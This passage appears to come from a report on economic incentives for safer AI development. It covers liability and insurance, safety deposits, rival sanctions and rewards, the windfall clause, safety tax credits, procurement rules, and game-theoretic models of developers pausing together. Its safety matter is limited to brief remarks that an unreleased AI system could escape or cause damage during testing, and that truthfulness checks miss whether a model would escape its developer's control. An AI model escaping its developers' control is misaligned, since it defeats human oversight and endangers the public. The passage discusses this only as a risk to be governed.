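For this reason, Weil also suggests requiring developers to carry insurance, both before training and before release, with coverage that increases with the dangerous capabilities of their models. A developer that couldn't persuade an insurer to cover a model couldn't train it. The requirement would apply regardless of warning signs or the developer's own view of the risk. But no insurer currently sells cover on that scale, so a large enough requirement would stop the most advanced training. Trout considers that outcome a failure, though someone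 who thinks the danger is high might consider it the right response to a risk nobody will insure.

### Which harms developers already pay for

Liability works best when victims can show who harmed them and the developer can afford to pay. The clearest case is copyright, where Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement. Sellers reports that the company's insurance didn't pay all of it, which gives Anthropic and its competitors a direct reason to be more careful about where they get their training data.

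Families have sued AI companies over chatbots that allegedly encouraged suicide. A 1996 US law protects websites from liability for most of what their users post, but analysts at Moody's think it will protect AI companies less, because their models help create the content. If courts agree, developers will have to weigh the damages they might owe for a dangerous conversation against the revenue from a more engaging chatbot. The threat of lawsuits should influence developers because they can easily pay these claims in full, provided victims can prove negligence or the law doesn't require them to.

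Liability is a weaker incentive when victims can't trace the harm to an AI model. If a criminal uses a model to find a flaw in a hospital's software and write an attack, the hospital may never learn that a model was involved. Other harms are too small or too widely spread for anyone to sue over. If a chatbot talks someone out of apologizing to a friend, the friend has no claim against the chatbot's developer, and neither does a town whose newspaper closed partly because its readers switched to AI.

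Delay causes a similar problem. Asbestos injured workers decades before most of them sued, and by then some of the companies responsible had closed. Managers of an AI start-up know that it might also close before the damage from its models becomes clear, so they have less reason to be careful.

Liability can't easily cover the effects of a race either. Weil gives the example of a developer whose release leads its rivals to hurry and take less care. If one of them then causes a disaster, the victims can sue that rival, but holding the first developer responsible would be neither fair nor practical.

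Liability fails most seriously in catastrophes. Victims could probably identify the developer, but it couldn't pay them, and today's insurers would add very little. Strict liability doesn't fix this, because it changes when a company owes money without increasing what it can pay. Requiring $2 billion of insurance would be a real improvement, mainly because it would give an outside insurer a reason to inspect the developer. For the largest risks, a government that wants developers to bear the cost has to charge them before anything goes wrong, through either compulsory premiums or fines for unsafe conduct.

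## Fines, rewards and shared profits

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, proposes a fine for unsafe conduct that applies even if no accident occurs. A developer would deposit money with an independent custodian before releasing a very advanced system, and would lose the deposit if it released the system without a safety certificate.

In Tan's model, a disaster costs each of two developers *D*. The prospect of this loss doesn't deter either from releasing a system, because each would suffer the same disaster if its rival released first. Tan therefore sets the deposit at 2*D*. This assumes that a developer loses its deposit only if its system proves to be misaligned. If a developer loses its deposit for any uncertified release, the deposit can be reduced to 2*D* multiplied by the chance of disaster. With a *D* of $20 billion and a 10% chance of disaster, the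 deposit would be $4 billion instead of $40 billion. Neither figure includes harm to anyone other than the two developers.

### Slowing unsafe developers, speeding up safe ones

Rivals can also penalise each other. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a short race for a huge prize in which safe developers can change their rivals' speed. Unsafe developers again move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. At that speed, incentives are needed when the risk of disaster is between 33% and 78%, because in that range developers end up working unsafely against their common interest.

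A developer might sanction a rival that was unsafe in the previous round by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to share research with it. The sanction slows both developers. If it slows each by one unit, the unsafe rival's speed drops from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher stops moving. The rival still wins, but it needs 198 rounds to finish a 100-step race instead of about 67. Han and colleagues measure success by average earnings per round, so the delay makes the prize worth less. Imitation then favours punishers over unsafe developers when the risk exceeds 60%, rather than 78%. If a sanction slows each developer by 1.5 units, neither finishes and the threshold falls to 33%.

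A developer that rewards a safe rival speeds the rival up but slows itself down. Rewards help only if the rival gains more speed than the giver loses. If a developer gives up 1.5 units of speed to add 3 to its rival's, the threshold falls to 44%, and rewards then reduce unsafe work more than sanctions that slow the developer imposing them by 1.5 units and their target by 3. In most other cases, sanctions work at least as well. Rewards also encourage freeloading, because a safe developer earns most by accepting help and giving none. Rewarders therefore stay rare, although they can move an industry away from unsafe work before freeloaders replace them.

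When the risk is below 33%, sanctions that are easy to impose and slow rivals a lot suppress fast development that would have earned the developers more on average. Rewards don't have this effect in the model. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when the level of risk is unknown and sanctions when it is clearly high. But the model again leaves out harm to outsiders, and that harm could make it right to suppress fast development.

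Fines taken from a developer's current revenue achieve little in a short race. Han and colleagues tried taking away an unsafe developer's earnings for any round in which it was caught, and their results still held because the prize was so much larger than those earnings. An effective penalty has to threaten the prize or delay the developer, so the FRONTIER Act's power to restrict a model for 45 days is closer to an effective sanction than a modest fine would be.

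Jensen (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, found that subsidising a much more safety-conscious developer often makes a race safer, but that subsidising one that is only somewhat more careful can often be harmful. In Armstrong's race model, a subsidy could do harm by helping a trailing developer catch up, because a leader with a narrow lead takes bigger risks.

### The windfall clause

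Another approach is to make winning less valuable. Under a windfall clause, developers promise in advance to give away part of their profits if those profits become extraordinarily large. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed it mainly to spread AI's wealth and support people who lose their jobs. Their illustrative scale works like income tax brackets:

| Yearly profit as a share of world output | Share of profit in this bracket given away |
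|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Apple's 2018 profit, about 0.06% of world output, would have triggered no payment. A developer that earned $5 trillion in 2060, when world output might be $268 trillion, would give away about $488 billion, or just under 10% of its profit.

Bova and colleagues added the clause to the version of Armstrong's model in which everyone knows everyone's capability, to see whether it would also make developers more careful. As before, a safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to a rival with enmity *e*. Suppose the winner gives away a share *τ* of the prize, and let *d* measure how much less developers value the donation than winning the money themselves. A *d* of 0 means they value it just as much, and a *d* of 1 means they consider it as bad as a disaster.

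A safe win is now worth 1 − *τd* to the winner. A rival's safe win is worth (1 − *τ*)*e* less than that, because only the undonated part of the prize still depends on who wins. Developers therefore behave as though their enmity had fallen to

*e*′ = (1 − *τ*)*e* / (1 − *τd*)

With two developers, the average risk of disaster is

*e*′/*μ* − *e*′²/(3*μ*²)

where *μ* is the highest possible capability and is at least as large as *e*′. The main example of Bova and colleagues has an *e* of 0.5 and a *μ* of 2. If *d* is 0.2, the formulas give:

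| Share of prize pledged | Effective enmity | Risk of disaster | Each developer's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 23% | 0.58 |
| 10% | 0.46 | 21% | 0.59 |
| 50% | 0.28 | 13% | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.06 | 3% | 0.77 |
| 100% | 0 | 0% | 0.80 |

The developers gain from pledging to give money away because they stop taking risks to win it. But the pledge has to be large to reduce the risk much. At the scale that O'Keefe and colleagues sketched, a clause designed to share wealth would take about 10% of a $5 trillion profit. That could raise about $500 billion for good causes, but it would slow the race so little that the risk falls only from 23% to 21%.

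Two other models support making the prize smaller. Gan assumed a 75% risk of catastrophe when three developers race. Cutting the winner's prize from a half to a quarter of the industry's final value reduced the risk to 49%, because each developer cut the share of its computing power spent on making its AI more capable from 50% to 8%. The size of the drop is only illustrative, since the starting risk is assumed.

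Tan would pay the loser instead of charity. If *q* is the chance of disaster and *I* is the cost of deployment, the loser's share of the prize must be at least

*qD* / (*I* + 2*qD*)

to stop competition from causing a release that would make the two developers worse off overall. With a 10% chance of disaster, a *D* of $500 billion and a deployment cost of $10 billion, the share is 45%. It approaches one half as the possible harm grows. A donation to charity would have to be twice as large, about 91% of the prize. A dollar paid to the loser narrows the gap between winning and losing by two dollars, while a dollar given to charity narrows it by only one.

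### Why a developer would sign

O'Keefe and colleagues expect developers to sign partly for their reputation. Signing could please customers, attract researchers who want to work for a responsible company, and make governments less inclined to tax or seize the developer's profits. The expected cost would also be low, because the developer would pay significant sums only if it made enormous profits, which is unlikely. That helps make the promise lawful for American companies, whose directors must serve the company's interests. The expected cost rises as enormous profits become more likely, so developers have more reason to sign early.

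The race model adds a financial reason. With two developers and the values above, each does better by pledging everything than by having no clause if *d* is below 0.42. With three developers, the risk without a clause rises to 32%, and the limit on *d* rises to 0.54. Developers then gain so much from safety that they would sign even if they liked the chosen causes slightly less than a rival's victory.

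A developer might still hope that its rivals would sign while it kept its profits. Bova and colleagues propose to prevent this by making the clause take effect only once every competitor has signed. No developer would then risk being the only one bound, but any developer, including a foreign one, could block the clause by refusing to sign. A leader so far ahead that it can take full safety precautions without the clause gains nothing by signing.

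### Whether the promise would bind

Bova and colleagues found that developers who signed early would rarely want to leave after learning who was ahead. This makes the promise more credible during the race, but not afterwards. A developer that has won safely has already benefited from its rivals' restraint, so it would only lose money by paying.

Courts might not force a developer to keep a promise to share its profits. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, an analysis of English law by a law student, identifies several ways a developer could avoid paying. If it broke the agreement before the profits arrived, a judge might dismiss them as too speculative and award little compensation. A court wouldn't order the developer to keep its promise if it had received nothing in return. The developer could also sell its technology to a buyer who didn't know about the promise, and the court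 wouldn't undo the sale.

Suppose a developer owes $488 billion but would have only a 20% chance of having to pay if it broke its promise. Breaking it would cost about $98 billion on average, plus legal fees. To make the promise easier to enforce, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving the developer something in return and letting a panel of experts value the lost profits. The developer could also promise a special class of shares instead of cash, because courts are more willing to order a company to hand over something unique. None of these measures is foolproof. O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest that developers make small payments before any windfall, both to test the system and as evidence that they meant to be bound.

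Shares seem the most promising, because the recipients would own part of the company before it became rich. But even ownership depends on a legal system that can enforce it, and a company with several per cent of world output might be powerful enough to resist.

### Tax credits for safety research

A government can also pay for some safety work as developers do it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025) proposes a 25% tax credit for research in eight areas, including alignment, security and interpretability. To qualify, a developer would have to spend more than it did the year before, publish its findings (with sensitive details removed) and maintain a public safety policy. The US Treasury and tax service would run the scheme, which would expire after ten years. In March 2025, the group began urging Republicans in Congress to add the credit to a budget package,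 according to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025).

The proposal leaves the value of the credit unclear. Haykel, in *AI Security Tax Incentives*, gives the example of a developer that spends $40 million on qualifying research and gets a $10 million benefit. A tax credit normally reduces the tax bill, so a $10 million credit would save the developer $10 million. But Haykel treats the $10 million as income exempt from tax, which would save only $2.1 million at the 21% federal rate.

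The example also applies the 25% to all of the developer's research spending. A company that raised its spending from $39 million to $40 million would receive a $10 million credit for $1 million of additional research. A 25% credit on the increase alone would cost the government $250,000. America's existing research credit similarly rewards only spending above a benchmark, at rates of roughly 11 to 16%, according to *Bad breaks*, from the Stanford economics institute SIEPR.

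Even a well-designed credit doesn't compensate a developer for lost time. In the earlier example, three months of testing would have left the developer $25 million worse off, mostly because of lost revenue. If the testing qualified, a 25% credit on its $30 million direct cost would save the developer only $7.5 million.

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel argue in *Racing to Safety* that a tax credit would make safety research more profitable without making capability research less so, which suits a government that fears losing the AI race to China. They also propose giving buyers incentives to choose secure products, and taking back tax benefits from unsafe developers to fund public safety projects.

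However, developers may respond to better safety research by going faster. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if developers kept their speed. Because they speed up, the risk falls only to 66%. A credit therefore works better alongside a measure that slows the race. Extra money may also help more when there are few competitors. In a model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, described in UChicago Harris' *New Research Finds Competition Can Make the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), giving developers more resources can improve safety in that case.

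### What governments require when they buy

Governments buy AI too, and can refuse to buy from a provider that offers no evidence of safety. In October 2024, the US budget office told federal agencies to manage the risks when they bought AI that affected people's rights or safety. AGORA's *OMB Requirements for AI Acquisition in Government* lists that policy as defunct.

Under a narrower requirement that followed in December 2025, agencies that buy language models must get enough information from the seller to judge whether the model is truthful and politically neutral, according to Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025). This gives providers a commercial reason to measure truthfulness, which is part of alignment. But neither truthfulness nor political neutrality covers whether a model would help a criminal or escape its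 developer's control.

Large buyers can also use their purchasing to weaken safeguards. In March 2026, the General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for much of the US government, published a draft AI clause that would stop sellers from maintaining safety restrictions, according to *GSA's New AI Clause*, an analysis by the law firm Baker Botts. After industry requests, the agency extended the comment period to 3 April and left the clause out of its next contract update, as *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026) reports.

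### What the payer must measure

These schemes require very different information:

| Scheme | What the payer must measure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions and speed rewards | Whether a developer was careful | Developers can hide cut corners |
| Windfall clause | Profit and world output | A developer can move profits or technology elsewhere |
| Tax credit | Spending on safety research | Developers can relabel ordinary research |
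| Purchasing rule | Evidence about a model's behaviour | Tests can miss faults |

The windfall clause weakens developers' motive to cut corners without anyone having to detect when they do. This is its greatest practical advantage, because a government that can't tell whether a model is aligned can still read its developer's accounts. But the clause does nothing about carelessness with other causes, such as overconfidence.

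Spending is nearly as easy to count as profit, but it is harder to separate safety spending from ordinary product development. Training on human feedback made models better behaved and easier to sell, so a developer would have paid for much of it without a credit. The proposed credit also covers research on how people and AI work together, which any company selling an assistant already needs. Sanctions and purchasing rules come closest to rewarding safety itself, so they depend most on tests and inspections.

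### Fines that keep developers out

Poor measurement does more damage when developers can choose whether to join a scheme. A larger fine discourages members from cheating, but it also makes joining less attractive because inspectors sometimes punish honest members by mistake.

Let *V* be the value of membership, *C* the cost of following the rules, and *G* the additional gain from secretly breaking them. Inspectors fine a cheat with probability *p* and an honest member with probability *h*. An honest member expects *V* − *C* − *hF* from a scheme with a fine of *F*, while a cheat expects *V* + *G* − *pF*. If staying out is worth zero and *p* is greater than *h*, developers will join and obey only when

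(*C* + *G*)/(*p* − *h*) < *F* < (*V* − *C*)/*h*

Suppose membership is worth $300 million, obeying the rules costs $100 million, and cheating brings in another $150 million. If inspectors catch half of all cheats and wrongly fine 10% of honest members, any fine between $625 million and $2 billion will deter cheating and still attract members. If they catch only 30% of cheats and wrongly fine 20% of honest members, the fine must be above $2.5 billion to deter cheating but below $1 billion to attract members. No fine meets both conditions, so the scheme needs more accurate inspections or more valuable benefits.

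A government can make a scheme compulsory, but developers may still be able to move abroad or stay out of that country's market. *V* is then the value of staying, which is higher in larger markets. For a voluntary scheme, *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes financing the benefits from the surplus the race creates and using the accumulated money to speed up safety research.

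Membership in an agreement is also worth more when more rivals belong, because a developer that slows down loses fewer customers to outsiders. If membership were worth $300 million when every rival belonged but only $90 million when a third did, the first few developers to join wouldn't recover the $100 million cost of obeying. They would stay out whatever the fine, although all would gain if everyone joined. An agreement that takes effect only when enough rivals have signed avoids this problem.

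## When rival developers slow down together

Developers may fail to slow down even when all of them want to. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and answered "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026). These remarks don't commit either man to a pause, but they describe a stag hunt, a game in which each player prefers to cooperate if the others do, but not alone.

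In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh work out when profit-seeking firms could sustain such restraint without a government to enforce it.

### Two firms and a safety threshold

The model has two firms. At every moment, each chooses a development speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability grows at that speed. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and society's readiness, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1.

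A disaster is possible only while the more capable firm is above the threshold. It can then happen at any time, and the risk stays the same or rises as the firm moves further ahead. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whereas in the game Pham and colleagues gave to language models, it ruins only the careless developer.

Four numbers determine what the firms do:

- ***α*** is the rate at which racing makes a firm's own profits grow.
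- ***β*** is the rate at which a racing rival makes those profits shrink. It is smaller than *α*, so profits still grow when both firms race.
- ***r*** is the discount rate, which is high for firms that care little about the future.
- ***λ*** is the effective hazard, the rate at which disasters arrive. If the true hazard rises as capability outruns safety, *λ* is the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same amount.

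Development costs nothing in the model, so firms slow down only to avoid a disaster. They are "pacing" when they advance together at speed *g*, staying level with the threshold.

### Where the cutoffs come from

Suppose both firms are level with the threshold and are deciding whether to race or pace. Racing adds 1 − *g* to each firm's speed. If both race, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), because the rival's progress takes back part of the gain. But both firms then face the hazard *λ*. Racing together is therefore better for them than pacing together when

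*λ* < (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*)

Below this cutoff, permanent pacing is impossible because a firm earns more by racing than it would if both firms paced. This holds even if its rival responds as harshly as it can, by racing at full speed too.

Now suppose one firm is slightly ahead and expects its rival to race whatever happens. If the leader slows to the speed of safety, it gives up (1 − *g*)*α* in profit growth. The rival's progress hurts it just as much as before, so it gets nothing back. In return, it avoids the hazard until the rival catches up. Slowing down alone pays only when

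*λ* > (1 − *g*)*α*

The two cutoffs give three ranges, if firms respond only to their current positions:

| Effective hazard | Equilibrium | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Racing, with no permanent pacing | Both firms prefer to race |
| Between the cutoffs | Either racing or pacing | Each firm will slow down only if the other does |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing, with no permanent racing | Slowing down can pay even against a rival that races |

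The middle range of risks, where the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other, has a width of (1 − *g*)*β*. It is wider when a firm loses more from its rival's progress.

### Slowing down alone

Fudenberg and Koh give an example with *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.5, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. They set the effective hazard at 0.9, between the cutoffs, so both pacing and racing are possible. If the firms start level with the threshold, pacing forever is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4 to each firm, measured in units of its initial profit rate, and racing forever is worth 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9) = 0.3448. Both firms would do 16% better by pacing, but they may still race.

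Suppose firm A is on the safety threshold with a capability of 0.20, and firm B is behind with 0.10. If A paces while B races, B catches up after 0.2 time units. What happens next decides whether A was right to slow down:

| A's choice | B's behaviour | Value to A |
|---|---|---|
| Race from the start | Races throughout | 0.3448 |
| Pace until B catches up, then race | Races throughout | 0.3396 |
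| Pace throughout | Races until level, then paces | 0.3699 |

If A slows down and B keeps racing, A gives up its lead for a short period of safety and ends up slightly worse off. A will therefore race if it is sure that B will. But A loses little by slowing down to see whether B follows, and should do so if it thinks there is at least a 17% chance that B will.

### The threat of renewed racing

Once both firms are pacing, either could speed up again. One way to prevent this is for each firm to pace until either speeds up, and then race forever. A firm that speeds up then gets the racing payoff of 0.3448 instead of 0.4, because its rival notices immediately and races too.

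The threat to race is credible because, when the hazard is below the upper cutoff, a firm does best by racing if its rival races. Fudenberg and Koh prove that this threat can sustain permanent pacing if the hazard never exceeds the cutoff and pacing is always worth at least as much to each firm as mutual racing. The result holds for many kinds of profit function.

Racing forever in response to cheating is dangerous, though, because a firm might wrongly accuse its rival. The pause would then end for good, and if the risk of disaster stayed constant over time, a disaster would eventually be certain. A milder strategy also works, in which the firm that is behind races only until it catches up while the leader waits, and then both slow down again.

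Pausing makes sense only if safety isn't too far behind capability. With a constant hazard of 0.9, tied firms in the example would pause only if safety could catch up within about 0.12 time units. Firms that want to slow down together therefore have a reason to start before capability gets far ahead of safety.

### Faster safety research and greater patience

Faster safety research favours pacing because racing then adds less to a firm's speed. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.6 in the example, the cutoffs fall to 0.4 and 0.8. A constant hazard of 0.9 is now above both, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. This result is more encouraging than that of Gan's model, in which developers sped up when safety research improved.

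However, safety research can't always rule out a race. If the hazard is zero at the threshold and rises linearly above it, racing remains an equilibrium when the rise is slow enough, even if safety advances almost as fast as capability can.

Patience helps when danger grows during the race, because a patient firm gives more weight to the later, riskier stages. In the example, where the hazard grows this way, lowering the discount rate from 3 to 2 raises the effective hazard from 0.9 to about 1.12, above the upper cutoff. With a constant hazard, patience doesn't affect the cutoffs. A start-up that must impress investors before its next funding round may be less patient than a large, profitable company, and so harder to hold back.

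The model also assumes that safety research continues at the same speed during a pause. If researchers need more capable models to make progress, pausing will slow the threshold too, and firms will have less reason to wait for it.

### Hidden internal models

The analysis so far assumes that each firm sees its rival's progress immediately, but real developers use new models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag, *L*, between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival can't see it. If a firm secretly starts racing, its rival doesn't notice until *L* has passed. By then the firm has built a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*, which it keeps when both firms race afterwards.

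With a constant hazard, the value of cheating is

*B*(*L*) = (1 − e<sup>−*kL*</sup>)/*k* + e<sup>−*kL*</sup>/(*k* + (1 − *g*)*β*)

where *k* = *r* − *α* + *gβ* + *λ*. The left-hand term covers profits before the rival reacts, and the right-hand term covers profits afterwards. In the example with a hazard of 0.9, this becomes

*B*(*L*) = 0.4167 − 0.0718e<sup>−2.4*L*</sup>

Pacing is worth 0.4, and cheating is worth the same when the lag *L* is about 0.61 time units. Developers can sustain pacing only if the lag is shorter than that. If the effective hazard is above the upper cutoff, they can sustain pacing at any lag, and if it is below the lower cutoff, they can't sustain it even with a very short lag.

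These time units are abstract, so it helps to try an example in years. Suppose racing adds 100 percentage points a year to the growth rate of a firm's profits and a racing rival subtracts 95, leaving 5% growth when both race. With a discount rate of 10% a year and a *g* of 0.5, the cutoffs are hazards of 2.5% and 50% a year. Between them, the same formulas give:

| Yearly hazard | Longest detection lag that pacing can survive | Longest pause that tied firms would accept while safety catches up |
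|---|---|---|
| 3% | 7 weeks | 1.2 years |
| 5% | 7 months | 4.6 years |
| 10% | 19 months | 8 years |
| 20% | 3.3 years | 9 years |

The growth rates are only illustrative, but they suggest that monitoring has to be fastest when the danger is moderate. Firms then gain little from pacing, so even a small head start can tempt them to cheat.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example to an evaluator such as METR working inside the company. This seems to conflict with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowing rivals' capabilities can make a race more dangerous. But developers in Armstrong's model choose their safety level only once, so they can use the information to race but not to respond if a rival cheats. Disclosing capability is more useful when developers already have a pacing agreement to protect.

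The lag model probably understates the temptation to cheat. It assumes that developers gain nothing from an AI system until they deploy it, but they can use an unreleased system to speed up their own research. It also assumes that unreleased systems are harmless, although one could escape or cause damage during testing.

### The suicide region

Tan also assumes that a disaster would hit every developer, but reaches a much bleaker conclusion. In Tan's model, first published in December 2025, two developers compete to deploy a very powerful system. In the main case, whoever deploys first takes the whole market.

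Let *V* be the value of the system, *π* the probability that it is safe, *I* the cost of deploying it, and *D* the cost of a disaster to each developer. The expected payoffs are:

- **deploying first:** *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- **coming second:** −(1 − *π*)*D*

The expected disaster cost, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same whether a developer deploys first or comes second, so it doesn't affect that choice. Deploying first is better than coming second whenever *V* is above *I*/*π*, however large *D* is. But deployment is profitable overall only when *V* is above (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*. Tan calls the range between these values the suicide region, where each developer would rather deploy first than come second even though it expects to lose money.

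Suppose the chance of disaster is 10%, *D* is $500 billion, and *I* is $10 billion. The suicide region then covers system values from about $11 billion to $67 billion. If the system is worth $40 billion, the developer that deploys it expects to lose $24 billion, but it would expect to lose $50 billion if its rival deployed first. Doubling the cost of a disaster raises the top of the region to $122 billion and leaves the bottom unchanged.

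Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that refrains from a first strike can avoid a nuclear war if its opponent also refrains. In the race Tan describes, a developer that holds back has no effect on the danger because its rival deploys anyway. Tan therefore expects that voluntary pauses and smaller disasters that serve as warnings will not stop the race unless they lead to rules that change the developers' payoffs.

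### What divides the two models

The disagreement comes from what each model allows developers to do:

| | Fudenberg and Koh | Tan |
|---|---|---|
| **Decision** | How fast to develop, at every moment | When to deploy, once |
| **Response to a rival** | Speed up or slow down | None after deployment |
| **Result of falling behind** | Lower profits | No share of the prize |
| **Effect of holding back** | Can lead the rival to hold back | None, because the rival deploys anyway |

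The effect of holding back matters most. Tan compares deploying first with coming second but not with a situation in which nobody deploys. Adding that possibility to the $40 billion example, and giving each developer an even chance of being first if both try to deploy, produces this game (A's payoff first, in billions of dollars):

| | B waits | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0, 0 | −50, −24 |
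| **A deploys** | −24, −50 | −37, −37 |

This is a stag hunt. A should wait if it thinks B is at least 35% likely to wait, and doubling the harm from a disaster lowers that threshold to 15%. Once mutual waiting is possible, a worse disaster makes waiting more attractive, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

Tan could reply that waiting won't last. If the system's value rises above $67 billion before safety improves, deploying becomes profitable even against a rival that is waiting. Each developer then has a reason to deploy just before the other. If both foresee this, the same reasoning applies at earlier and earlier dates, until the value is so low that deploying first is no better than deploying second. A pause with no credible plan for what follows could fail this way.

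Fudenberg and Koh's model seems closer to the current industry, in which companies release a series of models and can respond to each other's progress. Tan's model would fit better if one system could give its developer a permanent and decisive advantage. The threat of renewed racing deters a developer only if its rival will still be able to compete, so it may fail just before such a system is ready. Tan similarly argues that verification could calm the race early on, but that later a developer that learns it is about to lose could rush out an unsafe system. Tan therefore wants verification to come with an agreement to share the prize.

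The models' conclusions about danger also depend on whether stopping makes anyone safer. In an extension of *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a dangerous technology remains dangerous after development stops. Firms then respond to how fast the hazard is rising, so a high but steady hazard doesn't stop them. Raising the hazard by the same amount at every stage prolongs the race, even without Tan's winner-takes-all prize, because firms have less of a future to protect.

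### More than two developers

Both models have only two developers. Tan argues that the disaster cost would still cancel out with more developers, since it would appear in each one's payoff, but leaves a full analysis to later work.

Even a large group of developers can show restraint if they can all see what the others do. *Racing to Ruin* studies firms that can stop developing but can't restart. When only one firm is still developing, it stops once the danger outweighs the extra profit from continuing. So when two firms are left, one can stop and count on the other to follow. Fudenberg and Koh note that the same reasoning extends to any number of firms if each sees immediately when another stops.

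The argument is weaker when developers doubt each other. In these models the danger depends on the most advanced system, so one developer that doesn't slow down can keep increasing it. If a developer has four rivals and each is independently 90% likely to slow down, the chance that all four do is 66%. Violations are easier to notice when there are few developers, but *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* points out that developers must still pay to negotiate and verify each deal.

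Some developers may also be ahead of others. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* finds that a country far enough ahead may pause by itself when the risk of catastrophe is high, because it would probably win the race and so cause the catastrophe itself. But a country that is behind may keep racing because it fears losing control of its future.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) simulates a leading AI developer whose rival starts six months behind, and finds that the leader can pause alone for about 12 months before the rival overtakes it. That figure mostly reflects the simulation's assumption that the rival normally takes 12 months to catch up. The comparison of joint pauses is more informative. In the main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both developers race, 6.7% if both pause for 24 months, and 2.3% if both pause for 36. If AI advances half as fast, the risks with those same pauses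 are 26% and 10%.

### Doubts about rivals and about the risk

*Racing to Ruin* also considers the possibility that a rival will never stop, even when stopping is in its interest. In one example, each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. That can be enough for cooperation because the hazard is ten times the discount rate, but the outcome depends on how long news of a stop takes to arrive:

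| Average delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped | What willing firms can do |
|---|---|
| More than 2.3 time units | Stop together on an agreed date, though they may also race forever |
| Between 0.56 and 2.3 time units | Nothing, because every equilibrium is an endless race |
| Less than 0.56 time units | Stop first and expect a willing rival to follow |

When news that a rival has stopped travels moderately fast, each firm has a reason to keep racing until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. Both wait, so neither stops. When the news travels very fast, a firm benefits from stopping first because a willing rival will soon join it. Partial monitoring can therefore be worse than almost none when trust is low. The exact delays apply only to this example, but the result is a reason to test a monitoring system before developers depend on it.

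Developers may also disagree about the danger. Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know the hazard. If one firm in their main example believed it was 0.4 and the other 0.9, the more optimistic firm would race even if it were certain its rival would pace. The more worried firm's best response would be to race too. A firm that put the hazard above 1 might slow down alone, but this would reduce the danger only while it was the leader.

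Disagreement does even more damage in Tan's model if each developer thinks itself the safest. A developer that believes its own system would be safe with probability *π*<sub>self</sub> and its rival's with probability *π*<sub>rival</sub> has an additional reason to deploy first, worth

*D*(*π*<sub>self</sub> − *π*<sub>rival</sub>)

Suppose a developer puts these probabilities at 90% and 85%. With a *D* of $500 billion, the additional reason is worth $25 billion, more than the $10 billion cost of deployment, so the developer would rather deploy first even if its system had no commercial value. Both developers can believe that their own system is the safer one, and the more they fear a disaster, the stronger their reason to race. Shared safety tests might help by showing that neither is much safer than the other.

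### Harm that the developers ignore

Racing may be profitable for developers but still wrong because of the expected harm to others. If the hazard in Fudenberg and Koh's example were a constant 0.4, racing would be worth 0.4167 to each firm and pacing 0.4. The firms would race for a combined gain of only 0.033, even though a disaster would eventually be certain. If the disaster's harm to outsiders were more than about 0.28 times what one firm initially earns per time unit, the expected harm would exceed the firms' combined gain. The model leaves out the benefits of faster progress to customers, which a full accounting would include.

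Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms cared about even some of society's losses. If they don't, and no policy makes them pay for those losses, better monitoring can't help below the lower cutoff, because neither firm wants to slow down.

Tan's estimate of the socially best time to deploy leaves out harm to outsiders, as does Tan's proposed deposit. In the earlier example, deployment is worthwhile by this estimate once the system is worth $122 billion. If a disaster would also cost everyone else $5 trillion, the system would have to be worth $678 billion.

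Even an agreement that both firms keep may be riskier than the public would want. When *r* + *λ* is less than *α* and the hazard is constant and lies between the cutoffs, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which the firms take turns racing. Each firm earns more this way than it would by pacing, but the racing repeatedly exposes everyone else to a danger that pacing would avoid.

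## What developers have proposed and agreed

Whether a company should hold back depends on how far it trusts its rivals and on what it gains or loses in each outcome. The five factors that Askell and colleagues identified in 2019 all appear in one comparison. With two companies, cooperating is better when

*pR* + (1 − *p*)*S* > *pT* + (1 − *p*)*P*

Here *p*, which measures trust, is the probability that the rival cooperates. *R* is the payoff when both cooperate (the shared gains), and *P* is the payoff when both defect (the shared losses). *S* is the payoff to a company that cooperates while its rival defects, so a low *S* means high exposure. *T* is the payoff to a company that defects while its rival cooperates. Cooperation is more likely when *p*, *R* and *S* are high and *T* and *P* are low.

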